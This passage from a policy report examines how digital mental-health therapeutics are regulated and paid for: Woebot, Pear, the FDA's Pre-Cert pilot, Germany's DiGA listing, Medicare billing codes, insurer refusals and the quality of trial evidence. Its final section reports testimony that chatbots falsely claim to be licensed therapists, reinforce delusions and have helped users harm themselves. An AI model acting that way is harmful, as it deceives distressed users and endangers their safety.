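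Woebot had also done more research than one might expect of a company avoiding review. The Digital Medicine Society counts 16 trials, ranging from quick pilots to randomized trials, with more than 1,800 participants in total, an average of just over 110 per trial. By the same account, 1.5 million people had spent 74 million minutes with the chatbot, or about 49 minutes each.

In April 2025 the company announced that it would retire the app on June 30. Darcy gave the reasons to Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. Meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization had been expensive and difficult even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA had offered no guidance on how to test and validate products built on large language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy complains more broadly that AI is moving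 faster than the agency can regulate it. A team of nine stayed on to build a new product that would avoid the FDA.

That decision fits the avoidance explanation well, because a founder who had tried for years to get a product into the category concluded that it was better to stay out. But FDA rules can't be the whole reason for the closure, because Woebot had operated since 2017 without authorization. Perhaps a wellness chatbot could not earn enough to justify the more than $100 million the company had raised. By 2025 people could also talk about their problems with general-purpose chatbots, which answered much more flexibly than a script. Woebot had avoided the cost of authorization for its main product by selling outside the category, but it had not built a lasting business.

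### How much the category cost

FDA review fees were small compared with Pear's costs, which averaged about $370,000 a day in 2022. In the agency's 2023 fiscal year, the standard fee was $19,870 for a 510(k) application and $132,464 for a De Novo request, and small companies paid less.

Trials cost far more than fees, but federal research grants funded the two trials behind Pear's addiction apps, and researchers carried them out before Pear existed. Akili and Otsuka had to run their own. More than half of Pear's spending in 2022 went to selling and administration. Pear presumably spent much of that on the clinicians, states and insurers it had to win over. Needing a prescription and a payer was probably a heavier burden for Pear than the FDA's demand for evidence.

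The law firm Morgan Lewis takes a similar view of digital health generally. Its *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*, about the FDA's later TEMPO pilot, argues that authorization has not been the main barrier to access, because many products fall outside the agency's rules or under existing enforcement discretion. If so, the rules kept few competitors out, and a company that went through review gained little protection from those that hadn't.

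### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA had already tried to make its process less burdensome for software companies. In July 2017 it announced the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program, under which it would evaluate the company first and the product second. The FDA reasoned that a company that designed, tested and repaired software well would probably make good products, which should therefore need less review. More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

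The agency developed a process with four steps:

1. It would appraise the company's record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture.
2. It would use the company's level of certification and the product's risk to decide whether the product needed review before sale.
3. If so, it would carry out a shorter review that didn't repeat what it had learned in the appraisal.
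4. After launch, the company would monitor how the product performed and share the data.

In 2019 the FDA began testing whether this process gave it enough information to reach a sound decision. Staff applied it to products the agency had already reviewed and to new products that were also going through the normal process. Pear put Somryst through the pilot while the FDA reviewed an ordinary 510(k) application for the same app. Because the agency still had to complete the ordinary review, taking part could add to a company's work but not reduce it.

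The FDA never replaced normal review for certified companies. In its final report, in September 2022, it concluded that the approach was impractical unless Congress changed the law. The statute requires the FDA to decide on each device, and the agency has no general power to exempt a product because its maker is well run. The FDA also had few suitable products to test and could not require participants to provide more information than the law already required.

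De Novo classification creates a new device type that later products can cite, so easier requirements meant for a certified company could also have benefited competitors that the agency had never appraised. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned the program's legal basis as early as October 2018.

With the necessary powers, Pre-Cert might have made the category faster and cheaper to enter, but it probably would not have saved Pear. Insurers wanted to know whether an app improved patients' health, and they could not learn that from an appraisal of Pear's engineering. Pear made both reSET and the failed schizophrenia app, so appraising the company could not establish whether a particular app worked.

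### Why the rules for low-risk apps are light

Congress and the FDA deliberately left most of this software alone. A stress exercise that doesn't work usually wastes a few minutes, while a faulty pacemaker can kill, so the FDA concentrates on software that could endanger a patient if it didn't work as intended. Reviewing tens of thousands of apps would also take staff away from riskier devices, and many small developers would probably withdraw their products. According to the FDA's briefing paper, 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness. Many of them don't get consistent treatment, and for some, a free app may be the only help available.

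It also isn't the FDA's job to protect a company's investment in a trial. If a free exercise helps as much as a $1,000 course, patients are better off when the exercise replaces the course. The prescription companies have a valid complaint only if their products work better and buyers can't tell.

Buyers often can't tell medical devices from wellness apps, and the same briefing paper acknowledges that the mix of the two has confused users. The focus on malfunction also misses the risk that software runs perfectly but doesn't help, while the user puts off seeing a doctor. That is the top risk on the FDA's own lists for prescription apps. It remains when a company rewrites its claims, because someone with a severe anxiety disorder may well download the version for "everyday worries".

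Authorization could have helped buyers choose if it had shown that prescription apps worked better than the alternatives in the app store. But the FDA didn't require that comparison, and none of the pivotal trials for reSET, reSET-O, EndeavorRx or Rejoyn tested the product against a wellness app that patients could already download.

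## What happened when payment routes opened in Germany and in Medicare

The makers' explanation is easier to test than the other two, because Germany has required its public insurers to pay for listed treatment apps since 2020, and in 2025 Medicare began paying clinicians to supply some mental health apps.

### How Germany lists and prices health apps

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 created an insurance benefit for *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications), or DiGA. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, describes the process in its yearly report to parliament. A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes an app, or a patient with a suitable diagnosis requests it directly from the insurer. The insurer issues an activation code. Once the patient enters it, the maker can bill the insurer, and the patient pays nothing.

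The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps go on the list. Under a fast-track procedure, it has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and "positive effect on care". That effect can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how care works for the patient. An app in a lower risk class can join the list provisionally before anyone has shown that it helps. The maker then has 12 months to supply the evidence, or 24 with an extension, and BfArM should remove the app if the evidence falls short.

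Insurers have to pay for provisional apps too. For the first 12 months, the maker sets the price. From month 13, a price negotiated with GKV-Spitzenverband applies, but the negotiations can't begin until BfArM has ruled on the evidence. If the ruling comes late, insurers keep paying the maker's price, and the maker later owes them the difference.

Suppose an app starts at the average pre-negotiation price of €552, stays provisional for 24 months and then gets the average negotiated price of €227. The maker keeps the full €552 for every patient who activated the app in the first year, but must return €325 for every patient who activated it in the second. If BfArM rejects the evidence instead, the price from month 13 is normally zero, so the maker must return the full €552 for every second-year patient.

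Germany caps makers' prices, but loosely. The caps are based only on prices that makers chose themselves, and they generally don't apply to apps with fewer than 2,000 activations in their first year. Apps for rare diseases and apps whose main function relies on AI are also exempt.

### Use rose quickly, mostly because of one app

GKV-Spitzenverband's figures come from the billing data of every public insurer, though its commentary is partisan because it wants to abolish both provisional listing and free pricing. By the end of 2025, patients had activated apps about 1.6 million times, at a total cost of roughly €400 million, including more than €170 million in 2025.

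| Period | Apps activated | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to December 2021 | 65,000 | |
| 2022 | 145,000 | +123% |
| 2023 | 229,000 | +58% |
| 2024 | 427,000 | +87% |
| 2025 | 695,000 | +63% |

Germany provides the best evidence that doctors will prescribe treatment apps and patients will start them when someone else pays. German patients activated 82% of the codes they received, while Pear's patients filled 57% of their prescriptions in early 2022. The figures aren't quite comparable, because German patients get a code only after sending the prescription to their insurer, and some never send it. In a pilot of electronic prescriptions for these apps, patients still hadn't forwarded 80% to 90% of the prescriptions when the pilot ended.

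Oviva Direkt, an obesity app, also accounted for much of the growth in 2025. Its activations rose from 126,000 to 307,000 in a year, which gave it 44% of the market. Activations of all other apps combined grew by about 29%.

Payment alone can't explain Oviva's success. A second obesity app, zanadio, joined the list a year earlier and has almost the same negotiated price (€218, against €221), but patients activated it only 25,000 times in 2025. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes much of the difference between apps to marketing. German law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows it for DiGA. Some makers also work with telemedicine platforms, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and has a video call with a doctor, who certifies the diagnosis so that the insurer will approve the app.

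Oviva (2026) presents itself as firmly established in ordinary medical care, with family doctors writing 95% of its prescriptions. That figure excludes patients who went directly to their insurer, who made up a fifth of activations in 2025. Oviva also reports that one in four of its patients is using the app on a repeat prescription, which is a better sign because a patient who found the app useless would be unlikely to ask for it again.

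### Which apps stayed on the list

BfArM had listed 74 apps by the end of 2025 and removed 16 of them.

| How the app joined the list | Number | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With evidence of benefit | 14 | All permanently listed |
| Provisionally | 60 | 34 permanently listed, 10 still provisional, 16 removed |

Of the 50 provisional apps that had reached a decision, 16 failed. BfArM accepted the evidence for the other 34, although it narrowed the approved use of about one in five of them. This supports the makers' best reply to their critics, that companies would have run better trials if someone had paid them in the meantime. Germany did pay them, and most produced a trial, which took 20 months on average.

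GKV-Spitzenverband reports 40 negotiated prices, all between €185 and €260, although the makers' own prices for the same apps ranged from €204 to €2,077. The average negotiated price is €227.66 for apps that joined the list with evidence and €227.28 for those that joined provisionally. Germany therefore gave companies almost no financial reason to finish a trial before launch, apart from the risk of having to repay money later.

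### Insolvency despite guaranteed payment

The association knows of nine DiGA makers that had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, some of which then left the market. It describes one insolvency in detail, that of the company behind sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine.

sinCephalea joined the list provisionally in October 2022 at €690. BfArM removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit. The company went to court and won an emergency order that put the app back on the list while the case continued, so insurers had to go on paying €690. Insolvency proceedings against the company began in February 2025. A higher court's decision led to the app's final removal in January 2026. Insurers may have claims of more than €10 million in this case alone, and they don't expect to recover the money.

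The payment route itself can cause a company in this position to fail. During a long provisional period, each sale brings in cash but may also create a debt, and the maker has to settle these debts all at once if the evidence turns out to be weak. A cautious company would set the money aside, but a young one probably needs it to pay salaries and run the trial. It is unclear how many of the nine failed for this reason, since a company can also run out of money because of weak sales or high costs.

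GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers have given the industry €119 million in support. Makers can keep €56 million of this, the amount by which first-year prices exceeded negotiated ones. They owe back the other €63 million, which comes from later months, so calling the whole sum a subsidy is an exaggeration. Insurers also spent about €7.5 million in the first year on apps that BfArM later removed. That is a fairly modest price for finding out that 16 products had not shown a benefit. A bigger worry is the more than €25 million in refunds that the makers of removed apps may never pay.

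### The trials behind the listed apps

Germany's list also shows how much evidence a regulator accepts when its decision triggers payment. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications about the studies behind these apps. One of these, an earlier review, examined 39 randomized trials that companies ran to get their apps listed. In 29 of the trials (74%), the researchers either blinded no one or did not report whether they had blinded anyone. Only six trials used an active comparison, such as another program. Some lost up to 60% of their participants.

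Many of the trials compared the app with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing new, and may rate their health lower as a result. Most of the trials relied on patients' ratings of their own symptoms, so an app could look effective even if it did little. The FDA reviewed better-controlled trials for EndeavorRx and Rejoyn.

One person did all the screening for the review, and the search stopped in December 2024, so it misses newer trials. The review may also overstate the problem a little by grouping trials that don't mention blinding with unblinded ones. But several independent groups have made the broader criticism, and it is hard to argue that German insurers pay because the evidence is stronger there than in the United States.

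Insomnia apps provide the closest comparison. *Comparison of Product Features and Clinical Trial Designs for the DTx Products* (Hosono, Niwa and Kondoh, 2024) covers six insomnia apps from five countries and reports that they all taught the same core techniques.

| | Somryst (United States) | somnio (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main trial | 303 | 56 |
| Comparison group | Online education about sleep | Waiting list |
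| Price | $899 | €224.99, after negotiation |
| Cost to the patient | $100 to $899, depending on insurance | Nothing |

somnio had the smaller trial and the weaker comparison group, yet patients have activated it 67,000 times. Pear's three apps together had about 14,000 prescriptions in 2021. This is strong support for the view that a payment route matters more to sales than the quality of the trial. But somnio's success is also modest in money terms. At the negotiated price, its 17,800 activations in 2025 were worth about €4 million, roughly what Pear earned from all its products in 2021.

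### Paying for results

Since January 2026, German price agreements have had to include a component that depends on results. A 2025 draft regulation would require makers to report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. BfArM would publish the results, and makers would also give them to GKV-Spitzenverband for price negotiations.

Insurers and makers both dislike the new rules. The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband, expects more bureaucracy and no new knowledge. Ten industry associations made a similar complaint in a joint statement published by the drug makers' association vfa (2026). The timing is also a problem, because price agreements need a results component from January 2026, but the draft has makers start delivering data in April 2027.

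The objection about knowledge is a good one because these measurements have no comparison group, which was also a problem with the Massachusetts contract for reSET-O. The data could usefully reveal that nobody opens an app after the first week, but they can't show whether an app people do use is worth €227.

AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), a position statement from a large group of insurers, goes much further. It calls for an end to the current provisional listing and to letting makers set their own first-year prices. It also proposes that patients try an app for at least 14 days and pay part of the cost. The makers' association SVDGV objected to a separate plan, in a draft savings law, to cut prices as the number of prescriptions rises. It argued that payment would then depend on volume instead of benefit, and that negotiated prices already reflect the low cost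 of serving more people with software.

### Medicare's three codes

Medicare's route is much narrower, consisting of three billing codes that clinicians have been able to use since 2025. G0552 pays for supplying the app and getting the patient started, and G0553 and G0554 pay for the clinician's time in managing the treatment. Lakhan wrote in October 2026 that Medicare pays only if the app belongs to an eligible FDA device type and needs a prescription, and the patient is receiving ongoing behavioral care.

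The clinician must also have paid for the app, because it has no benefit category of its own and counts only as a supply for the clinician's service. If a patient buys an app from an online pharmacy, as Rejoyn's patients do, the clinician has paid nothing and can't bill for it under G0552.

Medicare sets national prices for the two management codes, but the regional contractors that process Medicare claims each decide what to pay for G0552. This is probably because the code covers products with very different prices, so any single amount would be too high for some and too low for others. The uncertainty deters small practices. A practice that bought ten courses at $200 each, the price of Rejoyn for uninsured patients in late 2024, would spend $2,000 with no national rate for estimating its reimbursement.

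| | Germany | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Who bills the insurer | The maker | The clinician |
| Who carries the cost until the insurer pays | The maker | The clinician, who has to buy the app |
| Who sets the price | The maker for a year, then negotiation | A regional contractor |
| Which apps qualify | Every app on the national list | Prescription apps of certain FDA device types |

In 2026, CMS extended the codes to ADHD software, which it had left out the year before. The change may not reach many people soon. EndeavorRx is for children, few of whom have Medicare, and EndeavorOTC appears not to qualify because it doesn't need a prescription. LumosityRx still had a waitlist in October. CMS is testing payment for outcomes through a separate program, the ACCESS model.

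### What private insurers did after Medicare moved

The makers expected private insurers to follow Medicare. Lakhan's count of 57 positions on 22 products, 54 of them restrictive, is early evidence on whether they have. The positions come from 12 documents by 10 publishers, and each records how one policy treated one product for one group of members as of October 4, 2026.

| Publisher | Restrictive positions | Other positions |
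|---|---|---|
| Anthem | 15 | 2 |
| Aetna | 14 | 0 |
| Blue Cross NC | 9 | 0 |
| Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Rhode Island | 4 | 0 |
| UnitedHealthcare | 4 | 0 |
| Cigna, Premera, Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Mississippi and MyHealthToolkit | 2 each | 0 |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Dakota | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 54 | 3 |

A restrictive position calls the product experimental, unproven or not medically necessary, or excludes it outright. Two of the other three positions are Anthem's conditional acceptances of the treatments for lazy eye. The third concerns a pelvic-floor device, and it is unclear whether the policy allows patients to use it at home. All three products need special hardware. All 30 positions on software that runs on an ordinary phone, tablet or computer were restrictive.

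Lakhan found no position on Motivista and at least one restrictive position on every other product. The refusals therefore include Somryst, although its trial was larger than somnio's. Blue Cross NC's nine refusals removed products from the pharmacy benefit, the route that the experts consulted by AMCP had thought most suitable.

Anthem's guideline addresses Medicare's new route most directly. Its refusal extends to G0552, G0553 and G0554 when a clinician bills them in connection with one of the listed apps, so a plan that follows the guideline would refuse to pay for the clinician's time as well as the software.

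Anthem published the guideline on October 1, 2026, but moved its content about specific products from an older document, so some of the refusals may be long-standing. Individual Anthem plans can choose whether to adopt the guideline, and state law or a member's contract can override it. It does not govern Medicare's own payments.

Lakhan did not design the sample to estimate national coverage. Lakhan chose the documents by hand, did not keep a full record of the searches, and already knew the insurers' positions while finalizing the rules for classifying them. Three publishers account for 38 of the 54 refusals. Lakhan also didn't examine any claims, so the study can't show how often insurers made exceptions or how often clinicians have used Medicare's codes.

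Even so, the documents fit the weak-evidence explanation better than the makers' explanation. Most of the refusals appear in medical policies, usually on the grounds that a product is unproven or unnecessary. The makers can reply that the codes are less than two years old and that few clinicians want to buy software in advance. That is a fair defense of the general idea of a payment route, but it also means that the codes have so far been a weak test of that idea.

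### Would a German system have saved Pear?

Insurers paid for only half of the courses that Pear's patients started. Under a system like Germany's, they would have had to pay for all of them. But because German insurers have no choice, their payments don't show that they consider the apps worth the money, and AOK-Bundesverband's demands suggest that many don't.

At German prices, Pear would have needed about 144,000 paid courses a quarter to cover its costs, which were $37.5 million in the first quarter of 2022. This assumes a price of €227 a course, or about $261 if a euro is worth $1.15. All the apps on Germany's list together averaged about 174,000 courses a quarter in 2025, so Pear would have needed more than four-fifths of a market that size. It could have charged much more, but only in its first year on the list.

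A company with lower costs or a much more popular app might do well. At its negotiated price, Oviva's 307,000 activations in 2025 would be worth up to €68 million, several times Pear's best annual revenue. Oviva treats a very common condition and sells at a low price to many people. Pear had planned to charge closer to branded-drug prices, and Germany's insurers have not agreed to pay more than €260 for any app on the list.

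## Whether FDA authorization raised the standard of evidence

The FDA had better-controlled trials for EndeavorRx and Rejoyn than Germany's regulator had for many of its listed apps, but two well-known products can't show what evidence usually supports an authorization. In *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*, Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026) went through 12,353 FDA records and found 45 products that use software to generate and deliver a treatment and that received an FDA decision between 2019 and 2022. They then searched a trial registry, a database of medical journals, FDA documents and the makers' websites for every public study of each product.

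### The public evidence for 45 products

The search turned up 436 studies, very unevenly spread. One product had 73, the median was seven, and five products had none.

| What the researchers could find | Products, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| At least one randomized trial in people | 31 |
| A pivotal randomized trial | 21 |
| Pivotal trial results available at first authorization | 9 |
| No results of any study available before first authorization | 24 |
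| No sign that any study had started before first authorization | 13 |
| No study of any kind | 5 |

Only one in five of these products had publicly available pivotal trial results on the day it was authorized. The share without a pivotal trial barely changed over time, from 52.4% of products first authorized between 2002 and 2019 to 54.2% of those first authorized between 2020 and 2022.

The FDA may have seen more evidence than the table suggests, because companies can give it data that they never publish. Amyx and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 20% and 51% of the studies mentioned in FDA documents were unpublished. Insurers, however, have to decide based on the evidence they can read.

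These 45 products are also a much wider group than prescription apps. Thirty-two combine hardware with software, five are software that connects or can connect to other devices, and eight are just an app. Twelve don't need a prescription. The most common health areas are muscle and joint problems, diabetes and women's health, which includes birth control trackers. None treats depression, anxiety or any addiction except smoking, so the study leaves out most of the products that made the industry famous.

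### Did the easier route let weaker products through?

Amyx and colleagues found no pivotal randomized trial for 21 of the 32 products (65.6%) that first reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The same was true of 3 of the 13 products (23.1%) that came through De Novo classification or premarket approval.

The same two percentages appear when the products are split by type instead of by whether they used the 510(k) route. No pivotal trial was found for 65.6% of the products that combine hardware and software, against 23.1% of the rest. If the hardware products are largely the same ones that used the 510(k) route, these comparisons can't separate the effect of the route from the effect of the hardware.

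Requiring fewer trials for hardware is fairly reasonable. The maker of a muscle stimulator can measure its electric current and show that it matches an older device's, in which case the effect on the muscle is probably similar. No instrument can compare the quality of two sets of therapy lessons this way, so equivalence is a much weaker basis for clearing an app.

### A chain of predicates

reSET opened the behavioral therapy device type to what the FDA's *Classification of the Computerized Behavioral Therapy Device for Psychiatric Disorders* (2017) calls the "less-burdensome 510(k) process". Each product cleared in this way can become a predicate in turn.

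By May 2025, seven software-only prescription products belonged to this type, according to *Decoding FDA Labeling of Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2025). reSET-O, Somryst and Rejoyn all claimed equivalence to reSET. DaylightRx, SleepioRx and MamaLift Plus, a program for postpartum depression, claimed equivalence to Somryst. The FDA cleared an insomnia program (Somryst) as equivalent to an addiction program (reSET), and an anxiety program (DaylightRx) as equivalent to the insomnia program.

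For the first of these steps, Pear argued, as Otsuka later did for Rejoyn, that a different disorder doesn't mean a new intended use. Pear's summary of the Somryst application, which Innolitics reproduces, lists what the two apps share: CBT through text, video and audio on a phone, a prescription requirement and a clinician's dashboard. These similarities have little to do with whether the lessons help anyone sleep. If the FDA had asked for nothing else, a company could have sold an untested insomnia treatment because a different treatment had worked for addiction.

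The special controls prevented that, because they require clinical data on the therapy "as implemented by the device", whichever predicate the company names. The table follows the chain from reSET to Daylight, as Big Health called DaylightRx in its application. Its sources are the documents Innolitics reproduces for Pear's apps and Big Health's summary, published by the FDA (2024).

| | reSET (2017) | Somryst (2020) | Daylight (2024) |
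|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | None | reSET | Somryst |
| Disorder | Addiction, mainly to drugs other than opioids | Chronic insomnia | Generalized anxiety disorder |
| Randomized trials | One, with 507 people | Two, with 1,149 and 303 people | One, with 351 people |
| Comparison group | Usual treatment, with no prizes | A general health website in one trial, fixed online advice about insomnia in the other | Online education about anxiety |
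| Version tested | Desktop | Web | The app itself |
| Last follow-up in the FDA documents | 12 weeks | 12 months | 24 weeks |

Daylight is two steps down this chain from the original product, but it has the most direct evidence of the three because Big Health tested the app it wanted to sell. Participants did not know which of the two programs the researchers expected to work. At ten weeks, about nine in ten people assigned to Daylight were still answering the anxiety questionnaire.

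The larger Somryst trial had much more missing data. Of the 574 people assigned to the insomnia program, only 250 had an insomnia score at week nine, compared with 342 of 575 in the other group. According to Pear's summary, the analysis used only the available data. People who found the program useless may have been more likely to drop out, which would make it look better than it was. The smaller trial is reassuring because it kept about nine in ten participants to week nine and found nearly as large a benefit.

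### Where the special controls left gaps

reSET-O shows how a company could meet the requirement for clinical data with an unconvincing trial. In the reSET decision, the FDA had stated that the product was not shown to be effective for people whose main drug was an opioid. Pear then named reSET as the predicate for an opioid app, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, and supported it with the Little Rock trial, which had missed its main outcome. The special controls require clinical data without requiring success on the outcome the researchers chose in advance.

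They also seem to require a test of the product itself, but the FDA read that requirement loosely. For all three of Pear's apps, it accepted trials of an earlier desktop or web version. ICER objected to reSET-O partly for this reason.

The boundaries of the device type were also a bit arbitrary. Somryst could cite reSET because the FDA treats insomnia as a psychiatric disorder for this purpose. Parallel also delivers CBT but treats irritable bowel syndrome, so it had to go through De Novo classification. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Parallel* created a separate device type for gastrointestinal conditions. When Mahana later moved Parallel from the web to a phone app, it cited the web version as the predicate, and the FDA cleared the app in 29 days, Lakhan reports. That is about as close as a predicate can get, although the comparison still depends on people using the lessons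 on a phone as they did on the web.

Following a predicate saved time, though less than the phrase "less-burdensome" might suggest. The FDA took 16 months to decide on reSET. According to the dates in FDA records, the review took just over a year for reSET-O and nine months for Somryst.

### Why the comparison group matters

Patients who use a treatment app may improve because of the therapy in it. They may also improve because they expect to, because bad spells tend to pass, or because spending time each day on their health helps. Many of the German trials compared the app with a waiting list, which accounts only for bad spells passing.

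A sham app is supposed to provide the hope and the routine without the therapy. It is harder to make than a placebo pill. Bos, Preller and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham*, describe two ways to get it wrong:

- If the sham is dull, patients lose interest in it, and the real app can look effective even if its therapy does nothing.
- If the sham contains some of the therapy, patients in both groups improve, and the trial can miss a real benefit.

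Bos and colleagues, most of whom worked for the drug company Roche or a consultancy, reviewed 313 comparative studies of digital treatments for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Only 68 (22%) used a sham treatment. Researchers had not validated any of these shams as placebos, though a few studies cited earlier work in which the sham had shown no effect. Most shams replaced the therapy with something neutral. Seven used a weaker version of the real treatment, which risks hiding a benefit, and seven used a different active program. The word game in the EndeavorRx trial belongs to this last group.

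Daylight was compared with an education program, which was a reasonable but imperfect control. The education program took less time to complete, so the Daylight group may have benefited just from spending more time on their anxiety. In earlier research that Big Health cites, people expected their symptoms to fall by 39% with Daylight and 32% with the education program, but they rated the education program as slightly more credible, so it probably wasn't an obvious sham.

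The trial of Pear's schizophrenia app is the clearest example of why a sham control is useful. In that 12-week trial of 112 people, the comparison group used an app that showed a timer but left out the coping strategies. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups, and the real app did no better than the sham. It might well have appeared effective if the comparison group had been on a waiting list instead.

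The FDA seems to have become stricter about control groups. In 2018 it accepted a comparison with usual treatment for reSET-O. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gallegos, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency later asked the developers of KIOS, another opioid app, to make a sham app for their trial, and reviewed the design before they built it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that reSET-O's apparent benefit could have come from having any app at all.

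The KIOS sham copied the look of the real app, including its login, colors and emergency contacts, but replaced the personalized support with facts about drugs and true-or-false questions. The researchers gave it to 21 people in stable treatment for opioid addiction and asked them to use it at least three times a week for four weeks, which 15 did. Of the 20 people interviewed afterwards, 19 had believed it was an active treatment, and users' average satisfaction score was 91%.

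Depression and quality of life did not change significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the sham was inert. But with 21 people and no comparison group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also didn't measure whether the sham kept people in treatment, as reSET-O was supposed to do. The study is better evidence that people will happily use a convincing app with no intended therapy in it, so high satisfaction scores for a real product do little to show that it works.

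### Authorized apps against unauthorized ones

To find out whether authorization raised the standard of evidence, one would compare trials of many authorized and unauthorized apps for the same conditions. But companies that already have good results have more reason to apply to the FDA, so authorized apps could have better evidence even if the agency's demands changed no company's behavior. Amyx and colleagues studied only authorized products, and they caution that companies seeking authorization may test their products more strictly than others do.

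*Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* (Lutz, Offidani and colleagues, 2022), a small review of 14 randomized trials of software-only treatments, gives a rough comparison.

| Comparison group | Trials | FDA status of the products by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Three completed and one planned | None cleared |
| Usual treatment | Three | All three authorized: reSET, reSET-O and Parallel |
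| Some form of sham | About half of the 14 | Mixed |

This evidence suggests that the FDA required more than a comparison with a waiting list but less than a blinded trial. The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because patients who get only their usual treatment also know they are missing out on the new one. The review is a weak basis for general claims because several of its authors worked for Click Therapeutics, and they chose some of the trials from their own knowledge of the field.

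Daylight allows a more useful comparison, because Big Health sold it without clearance under the pandemic policy and later applied for clearance. One of the waiting-list trials was for generalized anxiety disorder and was very likely Big Health's first trial of Daylight, published in 2020. The trial the company submitted to the FDA had a proper comparison program, so it used a stricter test for the same product when it wanted authorization. It might have done so anyway, since developers often start with an easy comparison and move on to a harder one.

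The insomnia programs suggest that FDA authorization did not raise the standard of evidence. Researchers had tested Sleepio against a placebo program by 2012, twelve years before the FDA cleared it. The web version of Somryst was on sale before clearance, and its pivotal trial began eight and a half years before clearance. Public research agencies in the United States and Australia paid for the two trials that Pear submitted for Somryst, so Pear used the regulatory category to sell a treatment that academics had already tested.

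The minimum standard of evidence is clearly higher for authorized apps, since a wellness app needs no study at all. It is much less certain that the average authorized app has better evidence than the average serious competitor without authorization, and for insomnia it may well not.

### The label, the special controls and the insurers

The special controls probably explain most of the difference in trial evidence between the behavioral therapy apps and the broader group of 510(k) products. All seven of the behavioral therapy apps on Lakhan's list have at least one randomized trial, and six of them came through 510(k) clearance. *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression* describes a sham-controlled trial of one of the six, MamaLift Plus. In the broader group that Amyx and colleagues studied, only 11 of 32 products from the same route had a pivotal trial.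 For the seven apps, the FDA had written a requirement for clinical data into the rules. That requirement may not explain the whole difference, because seven products is a small sample and a phone app is cheaper to test than an implanted device.

The judgment of individual FDA reviewers also mattered. The published special controls don't mention a sham, yet the KIOS developers had to make one. In 2025, Scott told the agency's advisory committee that the FDA looks for a reasonable comparison group, good blinding and a trial long enough to show a benefit. This flexibility lets the FDA raise its standard without a new regulation. It also means a company can't tell from the regulation what kind of trial it needs, and an insurer can't assume that two products of the same type passed the same test.

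Insurers can hardly have prompted the early trials, since researchers had started the ones behind Pear's three apps before Pear existed. Insurers' demands may have influenced later studies, because a company paying for a trial would like it to satisfy both the FDA and insurers. In Germany, many makers ran the less demanding trials that the regulator would accept, which suggests that the prospect of payment is not enough on its own to make companies run more demanding ones.

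The label "FDA-authorized" was much less useful than the rules behind it. It applies to Somryst, which has two randomized trials and a real-world study of more than 7,000 users, and also to five products for which Amyx and colleagues found no studies.

On balance, the category helped patients a little by keeping untested products out of one part of the market. The label may have done companies some harm by grouping well-tested products with poorly tested ones. Refusals to cover the whole category, like UnitedHealthcare's in 2023, hurt the companies with the best trials most.

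## Therapy software built on generative AI

Every patient who used reSET got the same 61 lessons, so a reviewer could read the whole treatment before the FDA decided on it. Products built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, generate each reply during the conversation, so nobody can read them all in advance. The FDA is nevertheless trying to fit such products into its existing device rules.

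According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI by November 2025, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. In December it cleared UpDoc. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol. That is a cautious use of the technology, since a chatbot that conducts therapy leaves much more to the model.

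### Why intended use fits a general chatbot badly

Intended use works reasonably well for classifying a fixed app, because the app's content usually matches the company's claims. Rejoyn's exercises and CBT lessons have little use beyond trying to treat depression. A user decides what a general chatbot is for, and might ask it to fix a spreadsheet and an hour later ask for help with a panic attack. If the company never offered the chatbot as a treatment for panic, the second conversation doesn't by itself make it a medical device.

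Andy Molnar told the advisory committee that millions of people turn to general chatbots for emotional support. Two academic researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told it that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and that language models can reinforce delusions and have helped users harm themselves. But the chair had opened the meeting by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion. The committee spent the day on products that companies might one day submit to the FDA, rather than the chatbots that people were already using and nobody had submitted.

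If the FDA classified products by how people use them, almost any popular chatbot would become a medical device for dozens of conditions. If it considers only what companies say, a small firm that openly offers to treat depression has to run trials, while a large firm that makes no such offer does not, even with a hundred times as many distressed users. The agency can also consider how a company designed a product, which might cover a chatbot with a therapist's name and manner but would probably exclude a general assistant.

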